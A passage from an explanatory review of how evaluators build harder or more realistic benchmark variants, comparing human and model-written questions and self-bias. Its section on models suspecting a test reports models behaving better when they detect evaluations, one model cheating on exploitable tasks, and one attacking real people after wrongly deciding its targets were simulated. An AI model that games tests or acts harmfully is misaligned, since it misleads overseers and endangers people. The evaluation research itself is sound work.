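| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The last two columns cover only the edits that fooled the model and kept the sentiment. Among these, people's edits were not significantly more or less natural than any program's. But fewer than 50 of the people's edits qualified, so the estimates are imprecise. The true difference between people and TextFooler could be anywhere from 0.67 standard deviations in people's favour to 0.41 in TextFooler's.

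The larger difference was in validity, where the programs did better. Multiplying the first two columns gives roughly 28 usable edits per 100 reviews for people and 92 for TextFooler. The feedback may have led people to make invalid edits, because the easiest way to change a model's prediction about a review is to change the review's meaning. Gardner and colleagues had advised editors not to watch a model's outputs, although for a different reason.

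Keeping the sentiment is a lenient standard for a long review. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". This reversed the sentence, but raters still gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. That may partly explain why TextFooler did well here, even though people rejected most of the film-review edits by TextFooler that they saw for AdvGLUE. Raters were also lenient about naturalness. BAE changed the same phrase to "one of the liest movies", and the edited version scored 3.7 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original.

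People chose different words from the programs. In a follow-up on the same data, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) found that people's replacements were typically a little under twice as rare as the words they replaced, while the programs' replacements were about 4 to 12 times as rare. People's choices were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except Genetic. The ratings showed no clear benefit from these differences, although they ought to make text read better.

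These results are a reason not to trust an edit just because a person made it, but they may not apply to fully rewritten questions. In the edits that qualified, people replaced only about 7.5% of the words, so most of the naturalness came from the original reviewer. The restriction also ruled out much of what people are good at, such as restructuring a sentence or inventing a believable situation. In a practice task, people writing reviews from scratch fooled the model 80% of the time, but Mozes and colleagues did not analyse those texts further.

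The programs have changed even more since then. TextFooler and its rivals often produced bad grammar, which modern language models rarely do. When a modern model rewrites a whole question, the more likely problem is that it fluently describes something that would never happen, which a study of single-word swaps can't measure.

### Borrowing changes from real editors

Another way to get plausible variants is to have a program collect changes that people have already made for their own reasons. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* for reading tests based on Wikipedia. Their program searches an article's history for a later version of the test passage, swaps it in, and keeps the question and answer. It drops questions whose answer no longer appears in the passage.

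One passage lists business leaders who studied at the University of Chicago. The question is which of them was chief executive of Goldman Sachs, and the answer is Jon Corzine. A later editor added several names, including Jon Winkelried, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both answered correctly before the edit and switched to Winkelried after it. The question is still fair, and the longer list is the sort of text a model might encounter.

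Most real edits had little effect on older models such as BERT, which lost at most 1.5% of their overall score on two versions of a reading test called SQuAD. Wu and colleagues then found the questions that edits had caused those models to fail, and gave these questions to newer models that had played no part in the selection. The table shows the change in the newer models' scores relative to their scores on the unedited passages.

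| Model | All edited passages | Passages selected for older models' failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.0% | −12.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |

All the edits came from the same source, so selection accounts for the difference between the columns. The figures illustrate Bowman and Dahl's objection that a test can consist entirely of natural text and still give a misleading picture of how often natural text causes failures. The search also chose which version of a passage to call the original, based on which order produced more failures, so some of the "edits" go from a later version to an earlier one.

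To check whether the failures were due to the models, Wu and colleagues took 210 cases in which at least one older model had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. Two people answered each question from the edited passage, and a third settled disagreements. They found the expected answer in 86% of cases.

The other 14% could matter a lot. GPT-4o's score on the selected SQuAD 1.1 questions fell 7.3 points, from 93.2% to 85.9%. If 14% of those questions had become unanswerable and GPT-4o failed them all, it would have lost about 13 points for that reason alone. That is an upper limit, since the 210 cases came from a different selection, and some of the 14% will be ordinary human mistakes. The people never answered the same questions from the unedited passages, so we don't know how many they would have got wrong anyway.

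The drops were larger on some harder tests, and largest on DROP, where 13 language models lost an average of 22%. This result is harder to trust because DROP involves arithmetic. If an editor changes a figure in the passage, the correct total may change too. If the old total still appears somewhere in the text, the question would pass the filter with a wrong answer key. The human check covered only SQuAD, so it could not have caught such errors in DROP.

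Wu and colleagues also found that vandalism was not noticeably more common among the failures than among the successes, and that it sometimes helped a model find the right answer. The position of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every older model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of those where one failed. A strange passage therefore doesn't necessarily lower the score on reading questions, though even a sensible edit can lower it by changing the sentence containing the answer.

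Artificial changes seem to test some of the same abilities as real ones. When Wu and colleagues retrained older models on passages with random typos, deletions and word swaps, the models often performed better on passages with real edits, and sometimes improved more than they did after training on real edits. An implausible change can therefore reveal a weakness that matters in practice, even if it is a poor guide to how often that weakness will appear.

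The method needs text with a public history of revisions. Bowman and Dahl also warn, of natural material in general, that the questions people ask a product depend on what they think it can do.

### Model-written questions about behaviour

Implausibility affects results most clearly in tests of what a model would do, rather than what it can work out, although most questions in these tests are not variants of a seed item.

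In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 possible risks, such as a desire for power or a willingness to collude with other AI systems. People wrote roughly a third of them and language models wrote the rest, with crowd workers checking samples. A 2024 audit compared models' answers to the two sets, which should be similar if both sets measure the same tendencies. GPT-3.5's answers differed by an average of 14 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

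Some of the model-written questions were broken. A few had notes such as "CORRECT" or "DON'T PICK THIS" beside the options. Others had stray formatting tags, no question, or ten or more exact copies. The auditors also found that the whole answer key was inverted for some categories, including power-seeking. An inverted key turns 12% into 88%, so evaluators should rule out that mistake before attributing a gap like Haiku's to who wrote the questions.

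The hand-written questions weren't a reliable standard either. The auditors found that these questions didn't cover all the relevant topics, and a GPT-4o mini judge rated their quality 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written questions and 7.5 for examples by Anthropic's researchers. The judge might have favored model-written text, even though it came from a different developer, but the auditors' own spot checks agreed with its ratings.

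The gap in answers shrank to 2 or 3 points with new questions generated by 2024 models, but only when the generator was told to write about the topics in the hand-written set. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from an early generator and a different choice of topics, and little from machine authorship itself.

Implausible answer options caused a separate problem, because a question that always gets the same answer can't distinguish one model from another. Many questions testing whether a model knows it is an AI had a wrong option in which the model claimed to be human, for instance by saying it loved spicy food. GPT-4o mini avoided these options even when the auditors told it to give the least self-aware answer it could.

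### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that a situation is artificial. This matters less for the river puzzle, where the right answer is seven either way. But in a test of honesty or caution, a model that behaves well only when tested gets a score that doesn't describe its behaviour elsewhere.

Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often write that they seem to be in a test and guess at its purpose, and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. The British government's AI Security Institute sees a wider problem in its tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes how several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report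 behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. The finding comes from the lab Neo Research. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

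Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognizing a test affects what a model does. Its investigators looked at Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect. Awareness could have made the model more careful in all of those transcripts, or less careful in some.

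Evidence is mixed on whether implausibility raises or lowers scores. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the task belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated on most of the other tasks designed as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. If it recognises traps and avoids them, its score on obvious traps will overstate its honesty. peralice describes the main comparison as very tentative, and it comes from a single task chosen as the most telling.

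Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations from real use. An artificial test can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

That comparison has the same weakness as comparing a seed item with a harder variant, because the test situations may have been more difficult. Hsu and Arnesen avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the tests the same and changing what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the true purpose of the test raised the score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score. The models that most often guessed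 the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. Such a gap might arise if, for example, a model mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence and continues despite a warning.

The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour told the model that it was being tested and that the test was about behaviour, which is a strong hint not to cheat. This may help to reconcile the two results. If that is right, whether a scenario looks like a test matters less than whether the model can guess what the test is for. The same could apply to puzzles. A model that expects a trick might read the bigger-boat question carefully and notice the change, or it might look for a trick in an ordinary question and reject the right answer. Neither study tested puzzles, so this is only a guess.

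Making scenarios more realistic can't fully solve the problem, because models sometimes mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

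Evaluators can also compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two. Real use then provides a natural standard for judging artificial tests of behaviour, roughly as Wikipedia's revisions do for reading questions. This comparison is easiest for a developer, who can see how people use its models.

None of this research shows that language models write less convincing scenarios than people do. No study seems to have compared how often models recognise hand-written and machine-written scenarios as tests. The closest evidence comes from the 2024 audit, where a simple program could separate the hand-written questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy, and from the newly generated ones with 70%. But a model that can tell a question was machine-written may still not recognise it as a test, since language models also write ordinary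 emails and reports. Researchers could compare human and machine authorship directly by giving people and a generator the same brief, mixing their scenarios with records of real use, and measuring how often a model suspects a test and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

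## Can language models write variants as hard as those people write?

In the closest comparison available, people wrote harder questions than a language model did. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests under the original writers' guidelines. Most models scored higher on its versions than on the human-written ones. But that version of GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, and no program can check an answer about a prose passage. For questions whose answers a program can compute, a newer method has produced variants that cut average scores by 20 to 30 points.

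### Two reading tests, written twice

CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroys everything a man called Parsons owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. Crowd workers edited each passage in three ways. A paraphrase edit expresses the negation differently. A scope edit changes what the negation covers, so that the guitar burns too and only the car survives. An affirmative edit removes the negation. A model gets credit for the full set, the original passage and its three edits, only if it answers the question correctly for all four.

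The other test is DROP, the counting and arithmetic test for which Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets. One passage lists auction prices for paintings by Basquiat, and the question is how much more one painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. A compositional edit adds a step by changing the question to how much more a 2016 sale brought in than those two combined. A temporal edit changes the order of events in the passage.

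When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions that had worked for crowd workers, at most a quarter of its scope edits were valid. They got better results by splitting the work into steps. For a scope edit, the model first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then changed the passage until that answer changed. For new questions, it wrote eight candidates per passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each run by prompting a language model.

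"Valid" here means that an item followed the guidelines, for example that a CondaQA question was about an implication of the negated statement, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject. One team member judged validity on 16 items for each promising prompt and on at least 100 for the final one. The larger samples were needed because a prompt chosen for doing well on 16 items will usually do worse on the next hundred. In the larger samples, the share of valid items fell from 100% to 88.7% for DROP questions and from 81% to 65% for compositional edits.

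Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared generated items with human-written ones and chose whichever fitted the guidelines better. The table gives the results as percentages, and the last two columns exclude ties.

| Item | Generated, valid (team's final check) | Generated, valid (16 researchers) | Human-written, valid (16 researchers) | Preferred generated | Preferred human-written |
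|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 96.5 | 77.4 | 64.5 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 88.6 | 64.5 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 35.5 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 98.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 29.0 | 19.3 |
| DROP questions | 88.7 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| DROP compositional edits | 65.0 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 18.8 | 34.4 |
| DROP temporal edits | 86.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

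(The published preference for generated affirmative edits is 20.0%, but that row then adds up to only 91%. The other figures imply 29.0%.)

Across all the questions and edits, the researchers preferred the generated version in 56 comparisons and the human-written version in 50, and 82 were ties. Gill and colleagues conclude that the researchers generally preferred the generated edits, but the difference is smaller than that suggests. The preference looks stronger among generated items that both the researchers and the team's judge considered valid, but that comparison excludes invalid generated items while keeping invalid human-written ones. The researchers and the judge agreed only about half the time on which generated CondaQA questions were valid, which is no better than chance.

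It is safer to say that researchers who inspected the two versions saw little difference in quality. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simple and followed the definitions literally, while crowd workers interpreted the rules loosely and sometimes added flourishes.

### Which version was harder?

To test difficulty, the team took generated items that its judge considered valid, had three people answer each one, and kept those on which at least two agreed. This left 59 CondaQA questions, 44 full sets, and 66 DROP questions, 50 of them with a usable compositional edit. Seven models took both versions of each test five times. The CondaQA scores are percentages correct, and the DROP scores are out of 100 and include partial credit for answers that overlap with the key.

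| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA questions, human | CondaQA questions, generated | CondaQA full sets, human | CondaQA full sets, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.7 | 83.0 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 83.9 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 32.6 | 50.9 |
| o3-mini | 75.2 | 92.7 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 40.5 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.2 | 90.3 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
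| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9 | 90.9 | 70.2 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 53.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 40.9 | 44.5 |

On DROP, every model scored 17 to 22 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. When models got credit only for answering both a question and its compositional edit correctly, they scored 10 to 34 points higher on the generated set. GPT-4 Turbo's advantage on the questions it had written was no larger than the other models', so self-bias doesn't explain the result.

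The CondaQA results are less clear. Six of the seven models scored higher on the generated questions, and Llama 3.3 scored the same on both versions. But Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on the generated full sets. Both did poorly on the generated affirmative edits, and the team found no pattern in their mistakes.

The order of the models on CondaQA's full sets also nearly reverses. GPT-4o comes last on the human-written sets and first on the generated ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 drop from the top two places to the bottom two. But the models' scores on the generated sets differ by at most 11.4 points, which is five of the 44 sets, so a new sample could easily produce a different order again. On DROP the ranking barely changes, and only Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places.

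Even on DROP, the gap probably overstates how much harder human-written questions are than generated ones, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on that sample but 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions from the same test. Its score on the generated questions was almost exactly 83.1 too, so by that measure GPT-4 Turbo's questions were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions. The team checked whether a higher share of numerical answers made the human-written sample hard, but the generated set had even more of them proportionally.

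The two versions also went through different filters. DROP's original writers had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, got wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Generated questions were kept only if two out of three people gave the same answer, which removes ambiguous questions and perhaps some hard ones. The human-written questions kept their published answers, including any mistakes. These differences could make the human-written questions look harder, but those questions had also been public for years, so any leaks into training data should have made them easier for the models.

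The study is therefore good evidence that following the guidelines doesn't make a question hard, and that a researcher reading the questions may not notice. It is weaker evidence that a model can't write hard questions, because GPT-4 Turbo was given guidelines but no measure of difficulty to aim for. Gill and colleagues say that searching for harder questions would mean repeating the whole study many times, with people validating and answering each new batch.

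### Can a model write a question that it can't solve?

Arguably, no prompt would help. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoBencher* that a generator's own ability limits the difficulty of its questions, which makes them unsuitable for testing stronger models. The generator has to supply the answer key, so the key will be right only for questions that an equally good model could also answer.

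This limit applies to a generator that writes a question before solving it, but not to one that starts from a known answer. For example, a program can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers and output a question asking for the factors of the product. The answer is already available, even though the program could never have found the factors from the product. Zhao and colleagues' reversed questions also start from a known answer, but their verifier restores the limit by discarding any question it can't solve.

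The factoring problem also shows that difficulty alone doesn't make a question useful, since every model fails this one. A LessWrong post, *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, warns that a model setting challenges for other models can exploit private information or computational complexity in this way. A useful method has to find questions that the generator couldn't have solved unaided and that still measure something.

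AutoBencher gives GPT-4 resources that the models being tested don't have. For questions of fact, GPT-4 reads a Wikipedia article, writes a question and takes the answer from the article, while the tested models have to answer from memory. For mathematics, GPT-4 writes a question along with Python code whose output becomes the answer key, and the tested models can't run code.

AutoBencher also searches for difficult topics. GPT-4 proposes five topics, writes 50 questions on each, and receives a test model's scores on them. It uses those scores to propose harder topics, and repeats this for eight rounds. To rule out trivia, Li and colleagues accept a topic only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

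AutoBencher measures difficulty as the error rate of the best model. In history, this was 10% on questions from MMLU and 44% on the generated ones. It rose from 6% to 32% in economics, from 40% to 48% in science, and from 39% to 51% in mathematics, where the human-made questions came from a test other than MMLU. Without feedback from earlier rounds, the generated history questions had an error rate of only 26%. ChatGPT scored over 97% on an earlier test whose generator wrote from memory but only around 60% on AutoBencher's, which also suggests that the Wikipedia articles matter.

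These figures need some caution. MMLU questions come with four options, while AutoBencher's printed examples have none, and removing the chance to guess from a list raises the error rate by itself. The text reports greater difficulty in every subject, but the table shows the best model's error rate on multilingual questions falling from 61% to 11%, so one must be wrong. Crowd workers found errors in 5% of the generated questions, too few to explain the increased difficulty in history or economics.

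The added difficulty comes mostly from obscure facts. One question, from an article on the Permian extinction, is about how far below normal a ratio of carbon isotopes is in buried organic matter. The answer is 2.0 to 2.5%. Many people have read the article, but few will remember that number. This is a fair way to find gaps in a model's knowledge, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants a harder variant of a reasoning question. AutoBencher also writes new questions on a topic, so there are no seed items to compare them with.

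### Building a hard problem from easy steps

In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) describe CHASE, a method that needs no outside information. One model builds a problem from small steps, each easy enough for another model to check.

Their mathematics problems start from seed items in GSM8K and a similar test, SVAMP. Suppose the seed item has the answer "Jack has 4 pens". The generator removes the question, keeps the story, and adds "Jill has thrice as many pens as Jack has now. How many pens does Jill have?" The new answer is 12, but the text no longer states that Jack has 4 pens, so a solver has to work that out first. The generator can extend the problem again from Jill's 12 pens, up to a total of eight steps. Two verifier models solve each new step separately, and the program discards the step if either model's answer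 differs from the generator's.

A chain like this is harder than its parts because mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 66% of the time. The verifiers never have to solve the whole chain, so they can check a problem they would often fail to solve.

The models often failed the finished problems they had written. GPT-4o-mini solved 48.4% of its own mathematics problems. GPT-4o correctly answered 55.3% of a set of questions it had written about long documents, with GPT-4o also judging the answers. For the document questions, the generator first writes a question and answer, such as how a tenant can refuse a rent increase, then scatters the parts of the answer across several documents. It adds other documents about similar but irrelevant matters, such as how to raise the rent on a sublet. *MDBench* (2025)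 also sets its reasoning challenges before a model writes the documents, and people validated 300 of its 1,000 questions.

Much of the difficulty of the mathematics problems came from a filter, though. Patel and colleagues started with about 1,500 problems and removed roughly three-quarters of those that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which left 500. If these figures are right, GPT-4o-mini could solve between 80% and 90% of the original problems.

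The chains still made a difference. As a comparison, the team asked a model directly for more complex versions of GSM8K questions and filtered them in the same proportion. GPT-4o scored 88.9% on those and 59.8% on the chained problems. The direct method was also much less reliable, since 34 of its 100 problems were ambiguous or had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. (The 88.9% presumably leaves these out.)

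Errors in the answer key accumulate along a chain too. If the verifiers miss a wrong answer in 1% of steps, nearly 8% of eight-step problems will have a wrong key. Discarding the problems that GPT-4o-mini can solve raises the share of wrong keys, as filters for difficulty tend to. Patel and colleagues didn't check every problem by hand, and they acknowledge that some are probably wrong or ambiguous and others use unnatural language.

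### Rewriting until a panel of models fails

Both methods measure difficulty but rely on models or a lookup for most of their checks. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programming problems, where running code can do much of the checking, in a benchmark called P2NPCBench.

The benchmark has 12 pairs of problems that look alike but differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. In graph colouring, for example, a solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. With two colours this is quick, because the first choice in each connected part settles all the others in that part. With three colours the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable (polynomial, in technical terms) as the network grows. Problems that have such a method belong to the class P.

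A model may recognise "3-colouring" from a textbook and recall the standard program. The rewriting is meant to prevent this. A rewriter could, for instance, describe the points as rehearsals, the connections between them as shared musicians, and the colours as time slots, without changing the underlying problem or its answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants, and a panel of four other models tried to solve them. The aim was to find the valid rewrite that defeats as many of the panel as possible:

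chosen variant = the *x* in *V* with the largest Σ δⱼ(*x*), summed over *j* in *A*

Here *V* is the set of rewrites that pass all the validity checks, and *A* is the set of panel models that solved the original problem. The term δⱼ(*x*) is 1 if model *j*'s program fails at least one test on rewrite *x*, and 0 if it passes them all. If three models solved the original and two of them fail the rewrite, the sum is 2. Corrupting a problem doesn't help the generator, because a corrupted problem shouldn't be in *V*.

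Sayeedi and colleagues put each rewrite through a set of validity checks they call a gate. Each of the 24 problem types has a reference solution, a program that the team tested and checked by hand. The gate runs it on every example in the rewritten text and rejects the rewrite if the output differs. It also tests any added condition against all the original inputs, and scans for missing limits and for names that would give the problem away. A model from outside the panel then has to solve the rewrite. Finally, a model from a different company than the generator's scores the text for clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness. To be accepted, a rewrite has to pass every test and reach a minimum score on all four.

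The loop runs for up to ten rounds:

1. The panel tries to solve the current version.
2. The verifier model works out which shortcut the successful models used.
3. The generator writes new versions that remove or disguise that shortcut, and the gate checks them.
4. The accepted version with the highest quality score goes into the next round. Models that failed no longer guide the rewriting.

The generator also receives a record of what worked in earlier rounds. If the shortcut is inherent in the problem and no rewording could remove it, the system instead looks for test inputs that make the surviving programs fail.

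Sayeedi and colleagues then tested twelve models on the originals and on the last rewrite in each series. Average accuracy fell by 29.6 points on the P problems, from 86.0% to 56.4%, and by 19.5 points on the NP-complete ones, from 61.4% to 41.9%. Accuracy fell by 52.3 points, from 99.0%, on the easy version of the clique problem, which is about finding groups of mutually connected points, but by only 7.3 points on the easy version of a matching problem.

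The gap between the two classes narrowed from 24.6 points to 14.5. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original gap reflected familiarity with textbook wording. That may be right, but a simpler description also fits. Both classes lost about a third of their original accuracy, so the class that started at about 86% lost more points than the one that started at about 61%.

Three undergraduates who take part in programming contests checked 480 of the rewrites, 20 for each problem type. They judged by majority vote that 20 (4.2%) changed the task or introduced an error, and the team removed those. At that rate, about 70 of the unchecked rewrites are also faulty. A fault rate this low can't explain a drop of 20 or 30 points. That is the main advantage over BenchBench, where faulty questions may account for some of the apparent difficulty.

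The rewrites are a weaker test of the best models than the averages suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, solved 94.4% of the rewritten P problems and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones, counting rewrites from every round. Even the four panel models, which the rewrites were meant to defeat, averaged 70.7% on the final versions of the P problems and 41.9% on those of the NP-complete ones. Hardening problems against those four may also exploit weaknesses specific to them and their close relatives.

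Difficulty is still limited, but now by the best available solver instead of the generator. The gate rejects any rewrite that an outside model can't solve, even if the reference solution shows that the rewrite is sound. Sayeedi and colleagues could drop this requirement, but then they would lose their check that a solver can work out the task from the new text.

The procedure is possible because the answers can be computed by running code. A reference solution gives the right output for any input, however strange the story around it, so a program can run most of the checks thousands of times without a person. Code can't do this for CondaQA, where a question might be whether Parsons could still play his guitar. Using a generator to make CondaQA harder would require people to check the answers in every round, which is the labour that Gill and colleagues wanted to avoid.

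### Harder at what?

A valid, harder variant can still test the wrong skill. P2NPCBench is meant to test whether a model chooses a method based on a problem's structure. Some of its rewriting strategies test this directly, such as making a hard problem appear to have an easy shortcut. Others, such as stating a limit indirectly or putting the goal after all the conditions, mostly test careful reading. The problem statements average 378 words, much longer than usual for programming contests.

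The failures also have mixed causes. Giving programs ten times as long to run raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so most of the failed programs were broken or wrong, not slow. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failed test cases on those problems, and nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or cut-off code. Such code therefore caused about a fifth of all the failures, and it has little to do with recognising an NP-complete problem. Misreading the input format caused roughly another eighth.

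Human scores on the same variants would help show whether people find them hard too. On the original CondaQA, people answered 81.6% of the full sets correctly, while the seven models scored 33% to 54% on the human-written sample. This gap suggests that the questions measure a real weakness in the models' reading. The undergraduates who checked P2NPCBench judged whether the rewrites were faithful but didn't have to solve them, so we can't tell how much of the added difficulty would also affect a human programmer.

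The same doubt applies to cheap changes of format, which need no generator. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) tests two such changes on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, putting two questions in one prompt and adding more answer options. Both lower the scores of more capable models, which leaves room for scores to rise on tests those models had nearly mastered.

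Arithmetic explains some drops of this kind, even when the model knows just as much. A model that gets 90% of single questions right will get both questions in a pair right about 81% of the time. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% with four options and about 62% with 26. Fewer lucky guesses can't fully explain the drop here, because going from 4 options to 26 lowered scores even when the extra options were obviously wrong. The models may have had trouble keeping track of a long list, which is a real weakness but has nothing to do with biology or physics.

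*WiCkeD* (2025) makes a change that is easier to defend, replacing one randomly chosen option with "None of the above". If this removes the right answer, the model has to reject all the other options, which takes firmer knowledge of the subject than picking the most familiar one. Across six benchmarks, 18 open-weight models lost an average of 12.1 points, and on three of the benchmarks the loss was similar when the models reasoned first. Some models lost more than others, which could reflect weaker knowledge of the subject or only a bias against choosing "None of the above".

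Evaluators could help separate these explanations with a control like Malek and colleagues' football fans. They could make the same change to questions that every model answers easily, such as asking for the capital of France with 26 answer options. If a model starts failing those, the format is causing at least part of the drop. Evaluators could also check whether the drop shrinks after extra training. The effect of pairing questions varied between models and weakened after fine-tuning, as we would expect if some of the difficulty came from an unfamiliar format.

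## Do automatic variants favour some models over others?

Yes, automatic variants can favour some models and penalise others. A model that writes the questions or grades the answers tends to score higher on that test than on tests its rivals write or grade. A target model, whose failures decide which questions stay in the test, tends to score lower than it should. People can cause the same penalty just as easily by writing questions to defeat one particular model. Either effect can reverse the ranking of two models that are close in ability.

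### Three models that each won their own test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build translation tests. For each language pair, a model wrote 200 texts with assigned topics and styles. All three models translated the texts, and the model that wrote them graded every translation from 1 to 6. Four of the tests involved translating into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo or Kurdish.

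The team ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks. They then calculated:

self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − the mean of its average ranks on the other models' tests

Suppose a model has an average rank of 1.2 on its own test, and 1.6 and 1.8 on the tests by its two peers. The mean for the peers' tests is 1.7, so the model's self-bias is 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5. A negative number means the model does better on its own test, because a lower rank is better.

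These are the results for the four tests into English combined.

| Translator | Rank on Gemini's test | Rank on GPT-4.1's test | Rank on Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Every model came first on the test it wrote. We can rank the models more fairly by comparing each pair on the test that neither wrote. Gemini beats Claude on GPT-4.1's test, Gemini beats GPT-4.1 on Claude's test, and GPT-4.1 narrowly beats Claude on Gemini's test. This ranks Claude third, although it won its own test by the widest margin.

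The formula treats the peers' tests as neutral, although each peer's test also favours that peer and so pushes the others down. Three equally good models would tie for first place on a fair test. If each model's own test puts it first and the other two joint second, all three have a self-bias of 1 − 2 = −1, even though none ranks higher on its own test than on the fair one. Xu and colleagues accept that they measure relative preference, not the distance from a true ranking.

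### Writing the test and grading it

A model can favour itself when it writes the test texts or when it grades the translations. The team isolated the effect of writing by keeping each model's texts but scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program that estimates translation quality. They isolated the effect of grading by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

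| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, because all three models favoured themselves significantly more when they did both than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more when they only graded. This comparison is rough because the grading-only tests used different texts, but grading produced more self-bias than writing for all three models.

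Many kinds of variant don't need a model to grade the answers, because a program can mark a number or a multiple-choice option.

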